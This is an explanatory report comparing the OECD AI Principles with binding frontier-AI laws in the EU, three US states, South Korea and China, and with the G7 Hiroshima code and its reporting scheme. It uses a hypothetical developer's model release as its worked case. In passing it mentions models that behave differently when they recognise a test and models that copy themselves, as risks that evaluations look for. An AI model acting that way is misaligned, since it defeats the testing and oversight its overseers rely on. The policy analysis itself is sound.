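# What the OECD AI Principles and national laws require before a powerful AI system is released

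## Which rules exist and what makes a rule binding

The OECD AI Principles are international guidelines for people and organisations that build or run artificial intelligence. They are part of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which the OECD's governing Council adopted in May 2019 and last revised in May 2024. The OECD, or Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries. Five principles concern everyone with a part in an AI system, and five recommendations concern government policy. The principles include safety throughout a system's life, continuous risk management and the ability of people to override the system. They are not law, but the European Union, three US states, South Korea and China have adopted binding rules on much the same subjects. A company about to release a powerful model has to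 know which of those rules apply to it and from what date.

A hypothetical developer with annual revenue of 2 billion euros has trained a model with 6×10^25 arithmetic operations, has used it inside the company for three months, and now wants to sell access in the EU, California and South Korea. In a variant of the case, training took 2×10^26 operations, a little over three times as many. California's law on the most capable models applies only in the variant.

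### Frontier models, training computation and release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It can write, program and analyse, whereas older systems did a single job. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so several legislatures use the amount of computation spent on training instead. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

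A language model consists of a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. During training, software feeds text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each step consists of multiplications and additions, and training computation is the count of them all. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate it with a simple product:

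operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 6×10^25 operations, which is the invented developer's figure. Twenty thousand chips, each completing 4×10^14 operations a second, would need about 87 days to do this.

The count measures the computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do because better training methods get more ability out of the same computation. It appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts and add it up before release. Under California's definition, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the total can keep growing after the original training run because it includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

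"Before deployment" ordinarily means before anyone outside the company can use the model, and the legal definitions are similar. California law defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving an outside firm access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model does not count. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* extends this exception to research. The corresponding event in EU law is "placing on the market", the first time a developer makes a model available in the EU.

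Usually none of these events happens while only the developer's own staff use the model. The hypothetical developer's three months of internal use therefore come before deployment, even though the model was doing real work during that time. The OECD puts less weight on the moment of release. Its AI system lifecycle has seven phases, from planning to retirement. Deployment is the fifth, and developers may repeat phases or take them out of order.

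Some legal duties begin before release. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. From January 2027, the Illinois act and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will both bar a large developer from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement requires little beyond names, addresses, owners and contact persons.

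### From declaration to treaty

A declaration is the weakest kind of rule. Governments endorse shared aims without taking on any legal duty, as 28 countries and the EU did at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. A company pledge is usually more specific, since the company that makes it also has to carry it out. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies pledged to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models. Because such pledges are voluntary, a company can normally withdraw one without anyone else's consent.

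An OECD Recommendation has somewhat more weight because a permanent organisation follows it up. It is not legally binding, but it is a political commitment, and the OECD expects Adherents, the countries that have accepted it, to do their best to implement it. A committee reports to the OECD Council on implementation. The Council can also adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and members have concluded binding agreements within the OECD, but they have done neither for AI.

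The force of a code of practice depends on the law behind it. A code sets out detailed methods, and companies choose whether to sign it. The EU's code for general-purpose models is voluntary, but the duties it explains come from the AI Act, so a developer that refuses to sign must still meet them in some other way. Technical standards, published by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, are also voluntary unless a contract or a law gives them force. In California, a large developer's safety framework, its written plan for finding and reducing severe risks, must describe how the developer approaches national and international standards, but the developer need not adopt any particular one.

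A statute binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and courts can enforce it. The EU's AI Act is binding in this way. It is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without first being written into national law.

Treaties come last because they bind states themselves, and a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach. But a treaty usually binds a company only after a government has written it into domestic law, so statutes are the strongest rules on the list for a developer deciding whether to release a model next month.

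Voluntary rules can also become binding. In the opening findings of California's statute, the legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The statute requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Each developer still writes its own framework, but once it is published, the state's Attorney General can sue if the developer doesn't follow it.

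### Four questions for any rule

Legal form is an imperfect guide to what a rule does. Statutes can include voluntary provisions. Under one clause of the California law, for example, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to disclose more than the minimum. It is more useful to check whether a rule specifies who must act, what they must do and by when, who checks compliance, and what happens if they fail to comply. A rule that specifies all four has operational force.

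The OECD principles state that "mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate" so that people can override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. They don't specify who must provide these mechanisms, so the developer, the business that buys access and the company that hosts the model could each assume that the job belongs to one of the others. A general clause calls on all "AI actors" to implement the principles according to their roles, but this narrows the responsibility only slightly. There is no deadline, and "as appropriate" leaves open what the mechanisms must be. The OECD committee reports on how the Recommendation is implemented, but no one inspects individual companies to check whether a particular model can be shut down. The Recommendation also sets no penalty. If a developer sold access to a model that it had no means of shutting down, it might break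 some national law, but the Recommendation itself would give no one a claim against it.

California, by contrast, requires a "frontier developer" to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model. The statute, available in full from AGORA, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained or begun to train a model above the compute threshold. The report must appear on the company's website and give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with the company's web address and a way to contact it. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people,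 or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon.

On the third question, no official has to approve the report, and the developer may publish it at the moment of release, so no one outside the company has to see it beforehand. Checking happens afterwards, when the public can read the report and the Attorney General, who alone can bring a case for penalties, can decide whether to act. On the fourth question, the penalty is up to one million dollars per violation, but it applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model has the same basic duty to publish but faces no fine under this statute if it fails to do so.

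All four questions have answers in the variant of the invented case, where the model was trained with 2×10^26 operations and the company's revenue is far above the limit. The test stops at the first question for the original model, which was trained with 6×10^25 operations. If the company has trained nothing larger, it is not a frontier developer and does not have to file any report with California.

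Whether a rule can be enforced is also separate from how much it demands. For example, California can fine a large developer that hides its risk assessment, but the statute gives the state no power to block a model because the published assessment is alarming.

### The main instruments in December 2026

The OECD Principles apply most widely but have the least legal force. In June 2019, leaders of the G20, a group of major economies that includes China, welcomed a set of principles drawn from them. The OECD Council revised the definition of an AI system in November 2023, with generative AI in mind, and added the language on overriding and decommissioning systems in May 2024.

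The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the AI Act, a general law on AI, in June 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk for AI systems, based on how they are used. Separate rules cover general-purpose models. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that every developer of such a model must keep documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale harm from those models. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year the Office held compliance talks, but the Commission could not impose fines.

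The Code of Practice for these models is a voluntary way to comply with the rules on transparency, copyright and systemic risk. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, as PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance* reported. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The Code is separate from a newer EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations have signed.

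California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually called SB 53, after its bill number. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the governor signed the act on 29 September 2025, with an effective date of 1 January 2026. The statute does not specify the effective date, which follows from the state's general rule on when new laws begin. Developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

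Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*) and a replacement text on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, 2026), so older descriptions of the law are unreliable. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, written while the bill awaited the governor's signature, describes a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and fines of up to 30 million dollars. The replacement contains no such ban, and its highest fine for breaking the main duties is 3 million dollars. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, under a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

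Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed an act that builds on the other two, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). The act shares most of California's definitions and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and commission audits start a year later.

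No comparable federal statute exists, but one could displace all three state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft has not become law. SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, supports the AI industry and imposes transparency and safety duties. Some of these duties apply only to models above a compute threshold that the government sets by decree. The Act also covers foreign companies whose activities affect Korean users.

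China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are administrative rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They bind companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, but do not cover research and development of services that the public cannot use. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

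| Instrument | Adopted by | Adopted or signed | Applies from | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI | OECD Council | 22 May 2019; revised 8 November 2023 and 3 May 2024 | No separate date | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Parliament and Council of the EU | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts as drafters; Commission as publisher | Published 10 July 2025 | When a company signs | No |
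| California SB 53 | State legislature and governor | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | State legislature and governor | 19 December 2025; replacement text 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Yes, from that date |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | State legislature and governor | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Yes, from those dates |
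| South Korea AI Basic Act | National Assembly | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | Yes |
| China Interim Measures on generative AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Yes |

If the invented developer releases the larger model in December 2026, the laws of all three of its chosen markets will already be in force. New York and Illinois are not among those markets, but access sold over the internet is rarely limited to particular states. If customers in either state are still using the model on 1 January 2027, the company will need a disclosure statement on file there too.

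## What the OECD principles ask of developers and governments

The operative text of the OECD Recommendation is about five pages long, and much of it deals with research funding, skills, data and inclusive growth. Six short clauses matter most to a company about to release a model: 1.2(b) on human oversight, 1.4(a) and (b) on safety, and 1.5(a) to (c) on accountability. Clause 2.3 covers how governments should regulate.

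The Recommendation recommends that the governments adhering to it "promote and implement" the principles. Companies are not adherents, but the text also calls on AI actors, whom the OECD defines as those who "play an active role in the AI system lifecycle", to apply the principles. These actors include the invented developer and a bank that buys access to its model and builds a customer-service assistant on it.

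### Oversight, safety and accountability

Under clause 1.2(b), AI actors should set up "mechanisms and safeguards", and the only example given is "capacity for human agency and oversight". The safeguards should also address uses outside a system's intended purpose, and misuse, whether intentional or not. A developer that sells its model as a programming tool should therefore consider that a criminal may use it to write malware, or that clinic staff may ask it about drug doses because nothing stops them.

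Clause 1.4(a) sets the basic safety standard. AI systems should "function appropriately" and pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risks in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. A general-purpose model has a great many foreseeable misuses. For example, anyone who builds a model that can teach chemistry can foresee questions about poisons.

Clause 1.4(b), on overriding, repairing and decommissioning systems, applies when a system risks "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour", which need not be harmful. Read literally, it would cover a model that flatters its users too much. A company can decommission a model on its own servers by switching it off, but it cannot recall copies of the weights that customers have downloaded, and the clause does not address that problem.

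Under clause 1.5(a), AI actors should be accountable for the "proper functioning" of their systems and for respecting the other principles. The OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that accountable organisations demonstrate this through their actions and decisions, and that if something goes wrong, they act to improve future outcomes.

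Clause 1.5(b) covers traceability, which means keeping enough records of datasets, processes and decisions that someone can later analyse an output or answer an inquiry. If the bank's assistant gives a customer false information about a loan, the developer should be able to establish which version of the model was running and what data went into it. The clause doesn't specify how long to keep the records or who may demand them.

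Clause 1.5(c) comes closest to setting out a procedure. AI actors should apply "a systematic risk management approach" to each phase of the lifecycle, on an ongoing basis, and co-operate where appropriate with suppliers, users and others. How much each actor should do depends on its role, the context and its "ability to act". For example, a developer can retrain its model, but a bank using that model can only change the instructions it gives the model, restrict what customers may ask, or stop using it.

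### What the qualifiers do

These clauses usually use "should", where a statute would normally use "must" or "shall". The qualifier "as appropriate" lets the reader decide whether a measure is needed at all. "Unreasonable" implies that some risk will remain, so a developer has to weigh the likelihood and severity of a harm against the system's benefits and the cost of making it safer.

The phrase "consistent with the state of the art" raises the standard over time, since a set of tests that was among the best available in 2024 may be inadequate by the end of 2026. It also limits the standard to what current methods make possible. If no reliable method exists for finding out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a developer that fails to find out has not departed from the clause.

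Binding law often uses words like these too. Negligence law in many countries depends on "reasonable" care, and companies can work with that standard because courts have given the word some meaning over many cases. No court or tribunal decides cases under the OECD Recommendation, so unless a national court or regulator adopts the standard, each developer decides for itself what "unreasonable" means.

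### The principles applied to one release

Suppose the invented developer wants to follow the Recommendation before it sells access to its model. The Recommendation calls for risk management in every phase of the AI lifecycle, and the fourth of the seven phases is testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The company should therefore test the model and assess the risks. But the Recommendation does not list specific tests, so the company could spend two days or six months on them, and could use outside evaluators or its own staff.

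The Recommendation does not require the company to show the results to anyone outside it. Clause 1.3 calls for "meaningful information" about a system's capabilities and limitations, but it specifies no document, date or recipient. If the tests showed that the model gave substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the company itself would have to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. If it decided that the risk was acceptable, the Recommendation would not require it to get approval before releasing the model.

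The same clauses apply to AI systems of any size, including the version trained with 6×10^25 operations, the variant trained with 2×10^26, and a spam filter, so the principles cover more systems than the California statute. They also apply earlier in a system's life. Under clause 1.4(a), a system should be safe throughout its lifecycle, and the principles do not distinguish use by the developer's own staff from use by customers. They therefore cover the three months of internal use, although they have no special provisions for it.

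### What governments have promised

Under clause 2.3, governments should promote an "agile policy environment" that helps trustworthy systems move from research into use, and should consider controlled environments for testing them. Many countries call these regulatory sandboxes, where a firm tries out a new product while working with a regulator. The OECD cites one that Norway's data protection authority opened in 2020, and another that Spain and the European Commission created in 2022 to test the draft AI Act on real systems. Governments should also adopt "outcome-based approaches", which set a result and leave companies some freedom in how to achieve it, and should work together to make their rules compatible. They should review their existing rules "to encourage innovation and competition" in trustworthy AI.

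The clause does not call for a supervisor, licences or fines, so Adherents can satisfy it in very different ways. The OECD's 2024 report cites both a British white paper, with non-binding principles for existing regulators to apply, and the EU's AI Act, then close to adoption, as evidence of progress on it. Companies' duties therefore vary by country. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI rules, whether AI actors have to comply with the principles depends on how each Adherent implements them.

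The Council adopted the AI Principles under Article 5(b) of the OECD Convention, which lets it make non-binding recommendations. A Decision, which is binding, would still have applied only to states and affected developers mainly through national law.

AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first Adherents as the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. By December 2023 there were 46. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, and the OECD now gives the total as 47, though Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counts ten Adherents outside the OECD, which would make 48. The United States and South Korea are both Adherents.

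China has not adhered to the OECD AI Principles, but as a G20 member it welcomed the G20 AI Principles at the 2019 Osaka summit. The G20 principles came from the original OECD text, which had no clause on overriding or decommissioning a system, so China's support does not cover such a clause.

The only firm deadline in the Recommendation applies to the OECD's own Digital Policy Committee. It must report to the Council on implementation by May 2029, five years after the 2024 revision, and at least every ten years after that. The OECD invites individual Adherents to describe their policies, but the Recommendation doesn't require them to file anything.

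### What changed in 2023 and 2024

The 2023 revision changed only the definition of an AI system. The original 2019 definition covered systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. That suited a program for scoring loan applications better than a chatbot, which produces text and acquires many of its objectives in training without anyone writing them down. The new definition therefore covers "explicit or implicit objectives" and adds "content" to the list of outputs.

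The 2024 revision covered the whole text. The table lists the main changes from both years and takes the current wording from the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Subject | 2019 text | Current text | Year of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives of an AI system | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" | 2023 |
| Outputs of an AI system | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | 2023 |
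| Lifecycle | Four phases | Seven phases | 2024 |
| Human control | "Human determination" | "Human agency and oversight", including against misuse | 2024 |
| Stopping a system | No clause | Override, repair and safe decommissioning | 2024 |
| Place of risk management and traceability | Safety principle (1.4) | Accountability principle (1.5) | 2024 |
| Risks named in the risk-management clause | Privacy, digital security, safety, bias | Harmful bias; human rights, including safety, security and privacy; labour and intellectual property rights | 2024 |
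| Plain information for people affected by an output | No condition of feasibility | "Where feasible and useful" | 2024 |
| Reports to the Council | Within five years of adoption, then "regularly" | Within five years of revision, then at least every ten years | 2024 |

The OECD's 2024 report proposed the override clause in response to concern about humans losing control of AI systems. The report mentions that this concern was a key topic at the United Kingdom's November 2023 summit.

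Moving risk management out of the safety principle broadened its scope more than it strengthened the requirement. Under that principle, a company could treat risk management as a job for its security engineers. The OECD moved it on the grounds that risk management and traceability apply to all the principles and all phases of the lifecycle. The invented developer's risk register should now cover copyright claims over its training data as well as cyberattacks. But the clause still uses "should" and does not rank risks by severity. A developer could manage its copyright risks thoroughly, cover weapons in a few pages, and cite the same clause to justify both. California's law, by contrast, singles out catastrophic risk.

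*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper about AI products that cannot do what their makers promise, cites a complaint by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) that the OECD's revision softened the language on contesting adverse decisions and on algorithmic bias. The two versions partly support this complaint. Under the 2019 version, people harmed by an AI system were supposed to be able to challenge the outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. They should still get information that lets them mount a challenge, but the plain explanation is now due only where "feasible and useful", though it can now also cover the sources of the data. The OECD also added the word "harmful" before "bias" in the risk-management clause. It wanted to confine the clause to bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or that reinforces stereotypes and inequalities, but a developer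 could use the same word to argue that a skewed result did no harm.

### The evidence on implementation

The 2024 report to the Council gives the fullest account of what governments have done. Most of its numbers come from a database of AI policies. Twice a year, the OECD invites contact points in national governments to enter their policies, with details such as budgets and target groups. By January 2024, the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The 46 Adherents and the EU accounted for 850 of these, an average of about 18 each. Forty-one Adherents had a national AI strategy.

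An entry in this database is good evidence that a policy exists, but not that it works or that any company behaves differently because of it. The totals also can't show how much governments would have done without the OECD, because AI became far more prominent between 2019 and 2024 and many governments would have written AI strategies anyway. The count rises when more countries take part or when officials fill in the survey more thoroughly, and a government has little reason to enter a policy that failed.

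The OECD found that "evidence indicates progress" on all ten principles and recommendations. Its examples for the safety principle include a Canadian rule that federal bodies must publish an impact assessment before they launch an automated decision system, plans for a national data dictionary in Türkiye, and laws on self-driving cars in six countries. None of these requires a developer to test a general-purpose model before selling it.

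In December 2023 the OECD also sent a questionnaire to the delegates on its working party for AI governance. Most reported good results from adhering to the Recommendation, for instance by using it as a foundation for national policy. Some had difficulties, mainly in turning the values into "practical, actionable measures". Several thought the principles would not be enough without regulation. One wanted more work on whether the principles are effective against the risks of frontier systems.

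The report usually uses only words like "some" and "several", so it is unclear how many delegates held most of these views. Its two charts show that 17 respondents answered the question about the opportunities of generative AI and seven answered the one about its risks. The accompanying text says "most Adherents" named cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the main risks, but seven replies would be about 15 per cent of the 46 Adherents.

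The complaints probably deserve more weight than the praise. The respondents were government delegates describing the text to the organisation that wrote it, and their own governments had endorsed it, so they had little to gain by admitting that they found it hard to use.

Since February 2026 the OECD has had a second instrument, the OECD.AI Index. This composite measure turns many statistics into a few comparable scores. According to a technical paper (OECD, 2026), OECD staff collect 28 indicators for each country, estimate the missing values, convert everything to a common scale, and then weight and combine the results. The estimates and weights depend on judgement, and different choices could change how two countries compare.

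The OECD cautions that the Index is not meant as a ranking, that it provides no "absolute measure of implementation", and that changes in the results from one year to the next may reflect new data or indicators. The Index so far covers only OECD members, which leaves out Brazil, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the other non-member Adherents.

The Index's structure is the larger limitation for judging what happens before a model is released. Its five components match the five recommendations to governments: research, the digital ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and international co-operation. None matches the principles on safety or accountability, so if the invented developer skipped its tests altogether, its home country's score would probably stay the same. The Index also came too late for one of its original purposes, informing the 2024 review of the principles (OECD, *AI Index* page).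 The technical paper is dated 19 February 2026, almost two years after that review (OECD, 2026).

### Vague duties and a shared definition

Companies have run into the same difficulty as governments. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes the principles as offering "limited operational guidance for implementation teams". When principles are this vague, units of the same company can interpret a word like fairness or transparency differently, depending on their region, industry and experience with AI. On this account, even in a company that means well, two offices may reach different answers about the same model.

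The OECD has tried to fill the gap with separate guidance. Its AI Policy Toolkit, launched in 2026, is broadly meant to help governments put principles into practice, according to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*. It includes a questionnaire that officials can use to look for gaps in their policies. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* records regional workshops and 14 interviews with officials and development agencies, but no formal end-to-end test before the first release. Companies can voluntarily follow the OECD's due diligence guidance and take part in the Hiroshima reporting scheme.

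*Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, CAIDP's review of national AI policies, recommends firmer duties, with human oversight across the lifecycle, including a "Termination Obligation". Under the OECD principles, decommissioning should be possible "as needed".

Defenders of the principles can answer that they are meant to give lawmakers common concepts, so that a company doesn't face a different idea of AI in every country, rather than to regulate anyone directly. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* says the principles have "limited direct effect" but are useful for persuading officials, legislators and companies. For example, it says campaigners can cite the phrase "function appropriately" in clause 1.4(a) when they object to products that do not work.

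The definition of an AI system is the best test of this answer because anyone can compare the wording. According to the OECD's 2024 report, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the definition as revised in 2023. That claim is very nearly right for the AI Act. Article 3(1) of the Act and the OECD text both begin with a "machine-based system" and then share a run of about thirty words, from "for explicit or implicit objectives" to "physical or virtual environments". In both, the central idea is that the system infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

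The two definitions differ in how they treat autonomy and adaptiveness. The Act includes both in its definition, which says a system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The OECD only notes, in a separate sentence, that systems vary in both respects. A lawyer could therefore argue that software with no autonomy falls outside the Act but inside the OECD definition. Adaptiveness matters less because "may" makes it optional. The Act's phrase about autonomy had already appeared word for word in the OECD's 2019 definition.

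The shared wording is deliberate. In recital 12 of the Act, the EU's legislators explained that the concept of an AI system should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. The OECD and the EU may have influenced each other, since the OECD was revising its definition while the EU was still negotiating the Act. California's legislature also used much of this language, including "explicit or implicit objectives", when it defined an AI model in SB 53.

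The defenders are therefore right about the definition. But the definition matters little to the invented developer, because nobody would dispute that a large language model is an AI system. The exact wording matters for borderline products, such as a simple credit-scoring formula or a scheduling program that follows fixed rules. The developer's heaviest duties in the EU depend on another term, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and the Recommendation does not define general-purpose models. EU legislators had to write that definition themselves, along with the deadlines, the supervisor's powers and the fines.

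## International codes, reporting schemes and the treaty on AI

Several international instruments go further than the OECD principles. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the OECD publishes companies' reports on how they apply it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies made promises about dangerous models. In February 2026, the OECD issued guidance on due diligence for businesses that develop or use AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has drawn up a treaty on AI. The table compares these instruments on the four questions.

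| Instrument | Who must act | What, and by when | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code and reporting framework | Organisations that choose to take part | Test before release; report every year | OECD staff, for completeness only | Removal from an OECD web page |
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | Publish risk thresholds by early 2025; hold back a model that would exceed them | Nobody | Nothing specified |
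| OECD due diligence guidance | Businesses that develop or use AI | Find, reduce and report on harms; no fixed date | A government contact point, if someone complains | A public statement |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Adopt measures on AI risks | A conference of the member states | Negotiation between states |

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process at its May 2023 summit in Japan, and its digital ministers adopted the main documents that December. One of them, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, lists eleven actions for developers. The code is voluntary, and the G7 intended it for use while governments worked on more lasting rules.

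The code is much more specific about testing than the OECD principles. Under the code, developers should test at several points in a system's life, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". They should test in a secure environment and combine their own tests with independent outside ones. One method the code names is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. The risks to look for include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also covers bias, disinformation and chain reactions that could affect a whole city.

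The code asks developers to publish a report on every significant new release. The report should describe the safety evaluations, the limits on the model's performance and the red-teaming results relevant to whether the model was ready to leave development. The code also asks developers to keep model weights in a secure environment with limited access, and to guard against theft by insiders.

The hypothetical developer could turn most of this into a work plan. Under the OECD principles, its own staff could do all the testing, whereas the code also calls for outside testers. But the code doesn't specify how long the tests should last or what result should stop a release. It states that organisations should not deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but each organisation decides what counts as substantial.

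### What companies report to the OECD

The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025 and released version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. Organisations fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. To take part, an organisation must be based in an OECD member country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group that now works within the OECD), or another country that adheres to the OECD Recommendation. China is none of these, so companies based there are not eligible.

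Some of the new questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* concern the decision to release a model. They ask how an organisation sets the thresholds at which a severe risk would become "unreasonable", the word used in the OECD principles. They also ask who has the authority to approve deployment, what evidence they need, who has to sign off and which safeguards must be in place first. Frank answers would show outsiders whether anyone at the company can stop a launch, and on what grounds.

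Other questions cover isolating test environments and involving national AI safety institutes in red-teaming. A separate question covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence, often by using other software. Organisations tick the controls they apply, such as human approval for sensitive actions or a way to interrupt the agent. They can also answer "Not currently implemented", because the framework is for disclosing practices and sets no minimum.

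Reports are due once a year and mostly describe the organisation as a whole. A developer could therefore file a report in September, release a much more capable model in December and remain in good standing without describing the new model until the following September. The code calls for a report on each significant release, but the questionnaire only asks whether the company publishes such reports and how often it updates them.

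OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD can remove an organisation from its public listing for failing to report for over a year, giving information it knows to be inaccurate, or acting inconsistently with its report. Because staff don't verify the answers, removal on the last two grounds would probably depend on a journalist, a whistleblower or a court exposing the discrepancy. Removal is the only penalty, and being listed does not certify compliance.

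Organisations filed 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026 up to late November, according to the OECD's public list. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, eight from Japan and seven from the United States. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI all reported in 2026, as did a school in South Korea and the Paris transport operator RATP. Meta and xAI are not on the list for either year. Amazon's only report dates from 31 October 2025.

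Even organisations that promised to report have often not done so. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new questionnaire, including Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. By late November only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the public list, and Amazon and Mistral AI did not. The OECD accepts reports at any time and will use those that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis, so some of the missing reports may still come.

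### What the reports have revealed so far

The most thorough outside review of the first version is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026). They read the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the scheme. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on a specific model.

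Companies described their red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most didn't clearly separate measures in place from ones they were planning or piloting. A bank choosing between two developers could learn that both test their models, but not whose model had done better. Some developers of large general-purpose models, which face the most public scrutiny, gave less detail than smaller firms and linked to their own policy documents instead. Those documents can change after the report is filed, which makes it hard to see what the company was doing at the time.

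The questionnaire was part of the problem, because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which invites a yes and a paragraph of generalities. Version 2.0 combines tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can at least count how many organisations report a given practice.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises the first 20 reports, records participants' objection that an OECD ranking could penalise honesty. The objection has some force, because a company that admits to a failed test could rank below one that never mentions its tests. But as Bogen and colleagues point out, companies may also resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices. If nobody can tell a strong safety programme from a weak one, running a strong one does little for a company's reputation, and a voluntary scheme offers few other rewards.

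The first results from version 2.0 cover 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Of the organisations that reported, 26 build or deploy AI agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 20 of these 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessments that went beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems it can reach. That is low, given that the same model can do far more damage with access to a company's payment system than in a chat window. The figures probably also make the industry look better than it is, since they come from organisations that volunteered to report and described their own practices.

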